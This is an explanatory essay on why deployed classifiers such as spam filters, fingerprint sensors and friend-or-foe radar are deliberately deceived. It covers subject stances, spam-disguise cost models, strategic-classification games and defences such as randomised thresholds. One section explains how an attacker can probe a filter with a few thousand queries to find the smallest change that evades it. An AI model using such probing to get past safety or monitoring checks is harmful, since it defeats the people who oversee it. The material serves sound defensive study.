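# Cooperative and Adversarial Recognition: Why Classifiers in Use Are Deliberately Deceived

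## Recognition systems and the subjects they recognise

Recognition means assigning a thing to a category or an identity based on how it appears. Machines do a growing share of this work. Spam filters separate wanted from unwanted mail, border gates compare faces with passport photographs, banks score payments for signs of fraud, and radar equipment helps air-defence crews judge whether an approaching aircraft is friendly. Each of these systems is a classifier, which takes an input, such as an image, a file or a message, and assigns it one of several labels.

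The subject of recognition is the person or thing being classified or, if a thing has no aims of its own, whoever controls how it appears, such as the sender of an email attachment. Subjects have different stakes in the result. A traveller at a border gate takes off her glasses and looks into the lens because she wants the gate to open. A pedestrian who walks past a people-counting camera may never notice it. The sender of a computer virus wants a filter to label the file "harmless" and rewrites it until the filter does. Recognition is adversarial when some subjects behave like that sender, and a classifier that did well on travellers and pedestrians can then do very badly.

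People in several fields encountered this problem separately and gave it different names. These fields include biometrics (the automated recognition of people by their bodies and behaviour), computer security, machine learning and air defence. The law of war is also relevant because it permits some disguises and forbids others.

### From features to a decision

A classifier works on features, which are numbers or labels that a program extracts from the raw input. For an email attachment, they might include the file type, the age of the sender's web domain, and whether the document contains a macro, a small program that can run when somebody opens it. For a fingerprint, they are typically the places where a ridge ends or forks. The classifier combines the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. An attachment that scores on one side of the threshold passes, while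 one that scores on the other side triggers an alarm. In most modern systems, developers train the classifier instead of writing the rule for combining features by hand. They run many labelled examples through it and adjust its internal numbers until the scores separate the labels well. Then they test it on labelled examples that they didn't use in training and count the errors.

*An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems* (Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Carlos III University of Madrid that compared captured fingerprint images with stored references. Software computed a match score for each pair, and a threshold of 25, taken from an earlier performance evaluation of the same sensors, separated "matched" from "not matched". The researchers applied this threshold to 456 artificial fingers made of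 materials such as gelatine, latex and Play-Doh, and some matched. The software calculates the score from ridge patterns, without checking whether a living finger produced them.

A classifier that raises alarms can miss something it should flag, or raise a false alarm by flagging something it shouldn't. For a given classifier and stream of inputs, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A filter that flags every attachment, for example, has no misses but is useless. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each error does, which can differ between two users of the same equipment.

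In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, studied why armed forces fire on their own side. Its report, *Who Goes There*, contrasts two rules for dealing with an unidentified aircraft. Around an aircraft carrier in wartime, the US Navy treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could prove itself friendly, or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area held fire until they had positive evidence of an enemy. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both places, but letting an enemy through is far worse at the carrier. A single attacker can disable the carrier, whereas an intruder over a wide area still has to cross further layers of defence. People also shift their thresholds without meaning to. OTA found in training exercises that air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile,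 although nobody had taught them to.

### An assumption about behaviour

Test results predict performance in use only if the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Machine-learning textbooks state this condition as a requirement that the examples in training, testing and later use all be independent draws from one distribution. Engineers tend to associate breaches of the condition with changes in surroundings, such as a new camera, a different hospital or a snowy winter. But features also depend on what subjects do, so the condition also requires the people and files in use to go on behaving as they did in the test.

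The international standards for biometrics, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), make that claim explicitly. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) explains that many performance tests concern applications such as access control, where subjects cooperate and errors come from inexperience or poor guidance. It says that a lot of uncooperative behaviour in the test group "would render the determined error rates almost useless".

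Simple counting shows how much damage deception can do. Suppose a company receives 10,000 email attachments, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 194 alarms, of which 95 are correct, and about 0.05% of the files it passes are malicious. If the senders learn to disguise their files and the filter catches only 10% of the disguised versions, it passes 90 malicious files instead of 5.

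| | Undisguised files | Disguised files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 95 | 10 |
| Malicious files passed | 5 | 90 |
| Harmless files flagged | 99 | 99 |
| All alarms | 194 | 109 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 49% | 9% |
| All files passed | 9,806 | 9,891 |
| Malicious share of files passed | 0.05% | 0.91% |

A file that has passed the filter is now about eighteen times as likely to be malicious, and nobody has touched the filter. The same result follows in symbols. Let *p* be the share of malicious files in the incoming mail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The malicious share of the passed files is then

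*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When malicious files are rare, the denominator barely changes, so the probability that a passed file is malicious grows almost in proportion to 1 − *d*, which here rises from 0.05 to 0.90.

The change is also hard for the company to notice. The number of alarms falls from 194 to 109, as it might in a week with fewer malicious files. Rerunning the original test would give 95% again, because the test files aren't disguised. Lowering the threshold might catch some of the disguised files, but someone would have to check another 99 harmless files for each percentage point added to the false alarm rate.

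Adding disguised files to the test would produce a new detection rate, but that 10% would apply to only one disguise. ISO/IEC observes that in ordinary biometric testing, a large and representative group of test subjects gives error rates that should barely change with a different group. Attacks have no comparable population to sample from. Any mixture of materials that can carry a fingerprint pattern could be used to make a fake finger, and small changes in age, thickness or moisture affect the outcome. Tens of thousands of variants are therefore easy to define, and the results for one set do not apply to the next.

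The same standard gives an example of a misleading average, in which testers try ten kinds of fake on two systems. One system detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first system has the higher average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time. If something prevents attackers from using the tenth kind, the ranking reverses. An average over kinds of fake is informative when the kind is random, but a deceptive subject chooses it deliberately.

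### Three stances

Two questions are enough to sort subjects. Does the subject alter the evidence because of the system? And does it want the true label?

A subject is indifferent if it changes nothing in response to the system. The pedestrian under the people-counting camera is one example, but indifferent subjects can also have strong preferences about the outcome. A colleague who attaches a spreadsheet wants it to arrive, but she has not thought about the filter or changed the spreadsheet because of it. A wanted man who walks past a police camera in his usual clothes hopes it will make a mistake, but his hope does not change the image, so the error rate from an honest test still applies to him. Systems that watch crowds depend heavily on this indifference. ISO/IEC (2025) covers biometric systems that capture people passively and excludes those in which every subject takes part deliberately.

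A cooperative subject wants the system to reach the true label and alters the evidence to help it do so. Examples are the traveller who removes her glasses and a supplier who strips the macros from genuine invoices because they keep being quarantined. The supplier changes the files to get past the filter, just as a criminal might, but the supplier's files really are harmless.

A deceptive subject alters the evidence to get a wrong label. Deceptive subjects want different errors, and some errors are harder to cause than others.

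Concealers try to avoid being recognised as what they are, and any other label, or none, will do. Impostors need one particular false label, or one of a few that carry the privilege they want. In biometrics, according to ISO/IEC, impostors typically have to pass checks for fakes and image quality and then match somebody's record, while concealers don't need to match. Smearing glue on a fingertip may be enough to hide whose finger it is, but passing as a named colleague requires a copy of the colleague's ridges. One act can both conceal and impersonate. A burglar who wears another person's fingerprints hides his own identity and takes on a new one, and a virus that looks like an invoice does much the same.

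A decoy is an object that someone puts out for the other side to mistake for a real target. Examples are an inflatable tank and a computer set up to look like a company's customer database. Like an impostor, a decoy has a false identity. But an impostor wants the benefits of the label, while a decoy's owner wants the harm that comes with the label to fall on the wrong object, as when an enemy fires a missile at an inflatable tank. The owner is therefore seeking a false alarm, whereas a concealer seeks a miss. Attackers can combine the two tactics. In the disguised case above, the filter still caught ten malicious files among its 109 alarms. If the attackers also send 500 harmless attachments built to trigger the filter, those ten files will be among 609 alarms.

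### What biometric standards mean by "cooperative"

Biometrics specialists use "cooperative" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022) defines a cooperative capture subject as one "motivated to achieve a successful completion of the biometric acquisition process", which means the taking of a usable image or recording. The definition does not require the person to want the correct result from the system. The standard uses a separate term, subversive subject, for someone who attempts to subvert the system's correct and intended policy.

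The two properties vary independently, and the standard notes that a cooperative subject can be subversive. For example, an impostor with a latex fingertip places it carefully in the centre of the sensor, presses as instructed, and tries again if the image is poor, because his plan depends on a good image. He is cooperative and subversive in the standard's terms, and deceptive by the two questions above, because he wants the wrong label. Conversely, someone who turns her head away because she dislikes having her picture taken may be uncooperative in the standard's sense without intending to subvert anything.

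A product's test report can therefore state truthfully that all subjects were "cooperative" without saying whether any of them was trying to cheat. This ambiguity costs money when organisations buy systems based on such reports. In Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*, Sam Jefferies, head of biometrics at the UN refugee agency, says standards are used to make sure that vendors and partners all speak the same language.

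Biometric systems judge claims, and ISO/IEC defines false acceptance as accepting a claim that should have failed, and false rejection as rejecting one that should have succeeded. A claim can be positive ("I am the employee on this card") or negative ("I am not on this list"). Someone at an office door with a copied fingerprint wants the system to accept a positive claim that is false. A banned gambler who enters a casino in a false beard wants it to accept a negative claim that is false. Both want a false acceptance, but the person at the door needs the system to find a match, while the gambler needs it to find none. A low rate of false matches is therefore reassuring for the office, but it doesn't measure how often the casino's system would miss a banned gambler.

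The standards also separate the outward signs of an attack from the purpose behind it. Presentation attack detection is the automatic sorting of honest presentations from attacks, and a note in the vocabulary warns that it cannot infer the subject's intent. Lazarick's *Spoofs, Subversion & Suspicion*, a set of slides on draft versions of these terms, distinguishes two overlapping categories. A presentation is suspicious if the capture equipment can detect something odd about it, and subversive if the person means to defeat the system. Patterned contact lenses are suspicious, though many people wear them only for looks. An accidental scar or a carelessly placed hand is also suspicious without being subversive. Some subversive presentations have nothing odd about them. Because a detector can be tuned only to oddities, it will flag some innocent people and miss some attackers, however good its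 sensors are.

### Aircraft that answer and aircraft that do not

Armed forces divide the subject along another line. They distinguish techniques that need the target's help from techniques that do without it.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) needs help from the craft being identified. Early versions altered a friendly craft's radar echo. In 1937, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a later chapter of the OTA study, the British ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and used a switch to make the echo grow stronger and weaker in a known pattern. Two years later the US Navy got a similar effect from a set of rotating rods on top of a destroyer, a simple method that an enemy could easily have copied. Designers then moved to transponders, radio sets that answer a query. In the American Mark XII system, the interrogator sends pulses at 1.03 gigahertz and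 the transponder replies at 1.09. The ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different answers, enough to tell the operator which friendly aircraft is replying. An encrypted mode adds up to 32 coded pulses to the query so that the transponder can ignore queries from strangers.

The principle is still in use. The Pentagon set a June 2020 deadline for converting from the encrypted Mode 4, which had been in use since the 1960s, to Mode 5, which has newer cryptography (Breaking Defense, *Just like Top Gun*, 2020). In *BAE Systems' New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, D'Urso (2026) reported that a new combined interrogator and transponder had completed its certification.

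A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence of anything, since the aircraft may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken radio. OTA concludes that cooperative systems "are really just friend identifiers". How a crew treats a silent aircraft depends on its rules for firing, and the carrier's rule and the area defender's rule lead to opposite decisions.

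On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been malfunctioning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators who had just come on shift did not know this, so the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that IFF had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had left the problem essentially unaddressed. The U.S. Navy's own summary instead emphasises too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The accounts are compatible. The fault removed the evidence that the jets were friendly, and people then failed to use the other evidence they had. Cooperative recognition can therefore fail lethally even when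 no one is trying to deceive anyone, and ordinary testing and maintenance exist to find errors of this sort.

Non-cooperative target recognition does not need a reply from the target. It measures what the target emits or reflects anyway and compares it with a library of known signatures. In one technique, radar waves enter the engine's air intake and bounce off the spinning fan blades, which shift the frequency of the echo in a way characteristic of the engine type. But the engine type does not always identify the aircraft type. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that some F-16s fly with one manufacturer's engine and some with another's, while the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport share an engine type. A second technique uses radar pulses short enough to distinguish individual surfaces of the airframe. It requires a catalogue of every aircraft from every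 angle, and some types look alike from the front.

In principle these techniques can positively identify an enemy, which IFF cannot do, but the reference library they depend on is hard to build for hostile aircraft. NATO's *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998), the proceedings of a research symposium, records a common view that modelling, with scale models or computer predictions, was the only practical way to obtain data on these aircraft. A force can measure its own aircraft as often as it likes, but its reference data for hostile aircraft, which matter most to the decision, come from models. The assumption that cases in use resemble earlier cases is therefore weakest for hostile aircraft.

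"Non-cooperative" in this usage describes the technique rather than the target's attitude. An enemy pilot whose aircraft is identified by its engine's fan blades is usually indifferent in the sense defined above, because the blades are there to produce thrust and would look the same if nobody had radar. He becomes deceptive if he learns which features the radar relies on and alters them. Because of this risk, the OTA chapter concluded that the recognition algorithms would have to stay strictly secret, even from some allies.

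The cooperative technique can have deceptive subjects too. An enemy who records or guesses a valid reply can pose as a friend and fly through the defences. Mark XV, the planned successor to Mark XII, was meant to make this harder by using more possible replies and signals that are difficult to pick out of the background noise, but rising cost and complexity led to its cancellation in 1990. An enemy may be indifferent to a non-cooperative technique and still try to deceive a cooperative one, so the type of equipment in use does not determine which kind of subject it faces.

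### Hard cases

The owner of a phone with a face lock and a thief may both try to unlock it within an hour of each other, with the same camera, software and threshold. The owner looks at the lens and wants the true label. A thief wearing a mask of the owner is an impostor. A thief who tries his own face is making what Lazarick lists as a zero-effort impostor attempt. He means to defeat the system, but he has altered nothing, so there is nothing suspicious for it to detect, and by the two questions he counts as indifferent. This is the right classification for predicting errors, because the lock's ordinary false-acceptance rate, which comes from comparing undisguised people with other people's records, applies to him. A different rate applies to the mask, and ISO/IEC has testers calculate it separately for each kind of fake. The owner cares mostly about false rejections. One phone thus has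 at least three error rates, and a claim that it is "99.9% accurate" could refer to any of them.

Coercion is a harder case. A robber might force a bank clerk to put her own finger on the sensor of a vault. If the label is "this is the clerk's finger", she has unwillingly helped the system reach a true answer. If the bank treats a match as meaning "the clerk wishes to open the vault", the answer is false, and the misleading evidence was arranged by the robber, who controls how the scene appears to the sensor. We therefore have to fix the label before asking about a subject's stance. In Lazarick's scheme, a coerced presentation that follows the instructions is subversive but undetectable as suspicious. That seems right, because the fingerprint is genuine and a better fingerprint sensor would not help. A bank that worries about robbers needs other evidence of willingness, such as a second clerk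 or a duress code. The clerk may also resist by spoiling the print. ISO/IEC mentions a person compelled to unlock a device who covers the relevant feature so that the device will reject him. He is a concealer seeking a false rejection, and he has every moral right to do so. Calling him deceptive describes what he does to the evidence and does not imply that he is wrong to do it.

Two applicants for a programming job know that the employer will set a test. One spends three months writing programs, while the other gets hold of the questions and memorises the answers. Both have changed their evidence because of the test, and both score 90. The applicant who practised has also changed the fact behind the evidence. She is competent by the time she sits the test, so the label she wants is true, whereas the one who memorised is no more competent than before and wants a false label. Their answer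 sheets may be identical, but a fresh set of questions or a week at work would distinguish them. Real candidates usually have some new skill and some tricks for the exam, so their stance differs from question to question. A candidate can be cooperative on the database questions, because she learned the subject, and deceptive on the security questions, because she crammed the answers from a leaked list.

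The definitions also have to cope with a soldier who wants to surrender. He is an enemy, and an hour ago he lay under a camouflage net, a concealer in the plainest sense. Now he drops his rifle, stands up and raises his hands. He is altering his appearance because the other side is watching, and he wants them to assign the true label, which is that he has given up the fight. He is as cooperative a subject as the traveller at the border gate. A recognition system built on the rule that enemies deceive would throw away his signal at the moment when it is true and his life depends on it. (Other soldiers can copy the gesture and mean harm by it, which is why believing it is difficult.)

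Several experienced pilots told OTA's researchers that during the Vietnam War they switched off their IFF transponders on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even from their own side, would trigger a reply and reveal them. A pilot returning to a carrier needs the same transponder to convince the ship's defenders that he is a friend. The same pilot in the same aircraft is therefore a concealer over enemy territory and a cooperative subject on the way back. ISO/IEC notes that an individual is a capture subject only during the capture process. A stance is similarly limited to a subject's particular act, towards a particular observer and label. Because the make of the equipment and the person's character or allegiance don't determine the stance, a tester who reports an error rate also has to report what the subjects were trying to do at the time.

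## Why using a classifier gives people a reason to deceive it

People have a reason to deceive a classifier when its labels have consequences for them. Nobody bothers to deceive a spam filter that runs only on a researcher's laptop, because its labels don't affect anyone's mail. But if a mail company uses the same filter to move messages labeled "spam" to a folder that few people open, senders who earn money when people read their mail have a reason to rewrite it.

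Using a classifier gives people a reason to deceive it when three conditions hold. The label has consequences. Some subjects are worse off if they are labeled correctly. Those subjects find it easier to change the evidence than to change the fact behind it, and the false label is worth the trouble to them. Subjects who follow their interests will then change the evidence if they know roughly what the classifier responds to and have no scruples strong enough to stop them.

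Where no deception appears, one of these conditions is not met. The people-counting camera triggers nothing that matters to a pedestrian. The owner of a locked phone benefits from being classified correctly. An enemy pilot doesn't, but he can't easily replace the fan blades that identify his aircraft. A driver approaching a speed camera could fit a false number plate, but slowing down is easier and safer, so most drivers do that, as the authorities intended. Other subjects haven't yet worked out how the system operates. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that simple statistical spam filters did well at first, until spammers learned to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation.

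Putting the same equipment to a new use can also give people a reason to deceive it. If a shopping centre starts charging tenants higher rents when its people-counting camera records more visitors, the tenants have a reason to keep the count low.

### What a disguise costs and who pays for it

Suppose a filter scores every message and blocks those that score 5 or more. A spammer's message scores 7. He can lower the score by toning down the sales pitch, but each point costs him 1 cent in lost sales. This is his manipulation cost, meaning whatever he gives up to change how the message appears. Delivery is worth 3 cents to him. Getting just below 5 costs slightly over 2 cents, so he disguises the message and keeps nearly 1 cent. If the mail company lowers the threshold to 4.5, the disguise costs slightly over 2.5 cents and he still profits. At a threshold of 4, the disguise would cost more than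 the 3 cents he stands to gain, so he would stop trying to get past the filter.

In general, let *s* be the undisguised score, *t* the threshold, *k* the cost of each point and *v* the value of delivery. Disguise pays when

*k*(*s* − *t*) < *v*, or equivalently *t* > *s* − *v*/*k*.

The ratio *v*/*k* is the most points the spammer is willing to take off the message's score, here three. A threshold of 7 would have stopped this message if the spammer never disguised anything. Because the spammer does, the threshold has to be 4, and it would have to be 3 to stop spam that scores 6 before it is disguised.

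Lowering the filter's threshold from 5 to 4 hurts honest senders. Suppose that 200 of the day's 10,000 honest messages score between 4 and 5, spread evenly. They all arrive when the threshold is 5, but when it is 4 the filter blocks them all unless their senders react. If the senders know about the filter and can also lower their scores for 1 cent a point, they spend half a cent each on average, or $1 in total, for delivery that used to be free. Some honest senders may have to pay more, for example 5 cents a point if they have no software for testing their wording. If delivery is worth 3 cents to such a sender, she will pay only if her message is within 0.6 of a point of the threshold. If all 200 senders are in her position, 80 of the messages never arrive.

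The company could also keep the threshold at 5 and change the other quantities in the condition. Disguise is no longer profitable at that threshold if each point costs 1.5 cents instead of 1, or if delivery is worth 2 cents instead of 3. Raising the cost of manipulation only for spammers doesn't affect honest mail, and costs of this kind also make some signals between enemies believable.

### The game between a filter and a spammer

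A real filter may use thousands of features, and a spammer can choose which to change. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Each message *x* is a list of features with a true class *y*, malicious (+) or innocent (−). Adversary can change a malicious message *x* into *A*(*x*), while innocent messages stay unchanged. Classifier then assigns a label *C*(*A*(*x*)).

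Classifier's utility *U*<sub>C</sub>(label, class) is typically positive for correct labels and negative for errors, and Classifier pays a cost *V*<sub>i</sub> for each feature it measures. Adversary's utility *U*<sub>A</sub>(−, +) is what it gains when a malicious message passes as innocent. *W*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of turning *x* into *x*′, added up over the features that change. Averaged over all messages, the two players try to maximise

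*U*<sub>C</sub> = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*U*<sub>C</sub>(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − Σ *V*<sub>i</sub>]

*U*<sub>A</sub> = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*U*<sub>A</sub>(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))].

Adversary's best plan is to find the cheapest version *x*′ that Classifier would label innocent, and to send it only if

*W*(*x*, *x*′) < *U*<sub>A</sub>(−, +) − *U*<sub>A</sub>(+, +).

In the one-score example, the left side is *k*(*s* − *t*) and the right side is *v*. A spammer won't edit his message so much that it no longer sells anything.

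The filter in the study is naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that adds up the evidence each word gives for or against spam. Adversary therefore has to shift the total by a certain amount while giving up as little as possible, much like filling a knapsack to a required weight for the least money. Finding the exact answer can be slow, but finding a good approximation is quick.

Classifier can then do the same calculation in reverse. For a message *x*′ that looks innocent, it works out which spam messages Adversary would have turned into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

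*P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*′ | +) = Σ *P*(*x* | +), summed over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′.

If many likely spam messages have *x*′ as their cheapest disguise, the innocent look of *x*′ counts for little.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics discussion list. A delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer, minus 1 for each word added or replaced. In one version, the deduction for added words depended on their length instead. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message and 1 for missing spam, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages.

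| Spammer's method | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding up to twenty words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The filter designed to account for disguise recovered nearly all the lost performance against added words and about three-quarters of it against synonyms, without raising more false alarms. Spammers now rarely send their messages unaltered, so mail that resembles old-fashioned spam is more likely to be legitimate. However, these results overstate the strength of the defence, because the improved filter was given the spammer's exact costs, gains and methods, while the spammer believed he was still facing the ordinary filter.

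### Subjects who respond to a published rule

Many people who adapt to a classifier mean no harm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A college could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed, but parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

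In their model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which labels each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A second player, Contestant, represents the applicants and then changes their features from *x* to Δ(*x*) at a cost *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). Contestant's payoff is *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). Moving from −1 to +1 adds 2 to this payoff before costs, so a rejected applicant changes her features if she can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that *h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*)), where *h*(*x*) is the true classification of the original features.

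In the spam game only malicious senders adapt, but here deserving applicants do too, and a college and a good student both gain when she gets in. Hardt and colleagues contrast their model with earlier "zero-sum" games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and they count the work of Dalvi and colleagues among those. That description is too strong, since the money a spammer spends on disguise is a loss to him but not a gain to the filter. But the main contrast is right, because honest senders in the earlier model cannot adapt.

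Suppose the college wants families with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 more to win a place. The college can set the bar at 150. A family with 100 books buys 50 and gets in, while a family with 90 would need 60 and doesn't try. The college admits exactly the families it would have admitted if nobody had reacted. Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold shifted this way is close to the best possible rule, and that a fast algorithm can learn it from examples, whenever the cost of a change depends only on one value assigned to where the applicant starts and another assigned to where she ends up. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar conjecture, no fast method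 can always find even a rule that is better than the rules close to it.

The family with 100 books that buys 50 more is a cooperative subject. If the college had left the bar at 100, a family with 60 books that bought 40 would have been deceptive. The model does not account for real improvement. It scores Jury against the original features, so an applicant who actually becomes a better student in response to the rule counts as gaming it.

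The attic of books is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy that Hardt and colleagues quote as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure". The three premises explain why the law holds and when it doesn't. A measure stops being useful when people can change it without changing what it stands for, and benefit from doing so. A speed camera still works when drivers try to lower its reading, because the easiest way to do that is to drive more slowly. Even the number of books remains useful to the college if it knows how many books families would buy and raises its threshold to match.

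The families with between 100 and 150 books pay for that correction. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the least that a person who deserves acceptance would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all such people. They assume that people can worsen their features for free and that larger improvements cost more. Under these assumptions, they prove that if an institution gains accuracy by making its rule stricter than the one it would use if nobody adapted, the social burden rises. The strictest rule worth considering is both the most accurate and the most burdensome, and they argue that institutions should usually choose a less strict one.

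The burden is also uneven. In the mail example, honest senders who pay 5 cents a point bear five times the burden of those who pay 1 cent. Milli and colleagues show that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Their example is American credit scores, which even creditworthy people try to raise artificially, for instance by opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period.

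### Who moves last

In the experiment with added words, the filter missed 481 spam messages when the spammer adapted last and 93 when the filter did. Each side benefits from seeing what the other has already chosen. A defender can collect and label examples of a fixed attack and train on them, and an attacker can probe a fixed classifier by sending it variants and watching which ones pass.

Probing a classifier requires little knowledge of it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier and showed that he can efficiently reconstruct a linear one, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved that he often doesn't need to reconstruct the classifier to evade it. Their attacker has one message he wants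 to send, which the filter blocks, and one harmless message that passes. Each change to a feature makes the message less useful to him, and these losses add up. The proof covers filters for which either the blocked or the passing messages form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. These include linear filters and many programs that flag anything too far from normal.

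When the blocked region is convex, the attacker can set a limit on the total change to his message and test messages that each put all of that change into one feature, either raising or lowering it. With *D* features, this takes 2*D* test messages. If the filter blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it blocks every message within the limit, so he tries a larger limit. If one passes, he tries a smaller limit. Suppose a filter has 1,000 features and the attacker knows the size of the smallest change that gets past it only to within a factor of 1,024. In seven rounds, or at most 14,000 queries, he can find a change that works and is no more than 10% larger than the smallest. Nelson and colleagues give a refinement that needs fewer queries, and they prove that in the worst case no method can succeed with fewer queries than there are features.

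The attacker's task is harder when the passing region is the convex one, because their method then needs a number of queries that grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. Theorists count that as efficient, but for 1,000 features it means on the order of a million billion queries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), the longer version of the work, shows that the result also depends on how the change to a message is measured. If it is measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new messages, and the blocked region is convex, any method may need exponentially many queries to find a disguise close to the smallest possible change. The proofs also assume that the filter is fixed and always answers in the same way, and that the attacker knows its features and can test any combination of them, whereas a real spammer has to write an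 email that produces the combination he wants.

Many defenders first respond to probing by keeping the classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues object that information about a classifier leaks, that outsiders can often learn the classifier from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires openness. The query results support the second objection, since the attacker only needs to see whether each message was blocked or delivered. Secrecy still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to guess which features the classifier uses, set up accounts to test on, and send thousands of near-copies of the message he wants to deliver, which a watchful mail company could notice.

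Another answer is to make the decision partly random. In the spam example, suppose the company applies the threshold of 4 to one message in three, chosen at random, and 5 to the rest. A spammer who gets his score just below 5 now pays slightly over 2 cents for a two-thirds chance of winning 3 cents, which is worth 2 cents on average. Getting below 4 costs slightly more than 3 cents, as before. Neither pays. The company has deterred him as effectively as with a fixed threshold of 4, but it blocks only about 67 of the 200 honest messages between 4 and 5. (The scheme fails if he can cheaply resend a disguised message until a lenient draw lets it through.)

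*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) reaches a similar result in a more general game where neither side sees the other's choice in advance. The attacker weighs the reward of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs detection against false alarms. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, the defender must choose at random among several thresholds, and the attacker imitates normal behaviour within the range of most rewarding attacks. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) explains that randomising helps because an attacker who isn't sure which classifier he faces has to make more changes to evade it equally often. How much to randomise depends on the model, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*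 (2017) reports an analysis in which the best policy tended to be either randomising uniformly or not at all. Randomising also has a drawback for honest people, since two who send identical messages can be treated differently.

Retraining helps the defender only until the attacker responds. When Dalvi and colleagues let their two players keep adapting, the game never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. The spammer added words typical of honest mail. After the filter had retrained on that spam, it counted those words as suspicious, so he switched to others. Once the first words had disappeared from spam, the filter retrained again and stopped counting them as suspicious, so he returned to them. Ordinary methods for data that drift over time do not solve this, because they are designed for drift that happens regardless of the classifier, and here the classifier causes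 it. Retraining also needs correct labels for recent messages, including the spam that got through, which somebody has to find first.

### When it is better not to defend

All these defences cost something, and a rational defender may do best to leave some attacks alone. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, work out when. They compare an ordinary image classifier with one that its developers have hardened against tiny malicious changes to the image. The hardened classifier is less accurate on normal images by an amount Δacc and more accurate on attacked ones by an amount Δrob. If a share *r* of all images are attacks, hardening loses (1 − *r*)Δacc on the normal images and gains *r*Δrob on the attacked ones. The ordinary classifier is therefore at least as good when

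*r* ≤ Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

One well-known defence, tested on a standard set of small photographs, reduced accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Its break-even share of attacks was about 17%, and for another set of defences the share was about 10%. These figures come from models of the late 2010s, and a defence that reduces accuracy less has a lower break-even share. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the real share of attacks may be as low as 1%, in which case the defender should do without these defences even though attackers will certainly attack.

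The calculation is sound, but it treats every error as equally bad. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls from 17% to about 0.2%. An aircraft carrier's crew would consider a successful attack the worse error, while a mail company would be more concerned about losing honest messages. If losing one honest message is as bad as delivering 100 spam messages, lowering the threshold to 4 and losing 200 honest messages is worthwhile only if it stops more than 20,000 spam messages.

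The share of inputs that are attacks may also change. Samsinger and colleagues treat the largest share an attacker can control as given, and they admit that in practice neither side knows it. The argument from incentives implies that this share should grow when attacks succeed, because if spammers profit from getting disguised spam through a filter, other people have a reason to start sending it. A defender who decides to tolerate attacks when they make up 1% of inputs therefore has to keep measuring their share, including the attacks the classifier doesn't flag, since those are the ones that matter.

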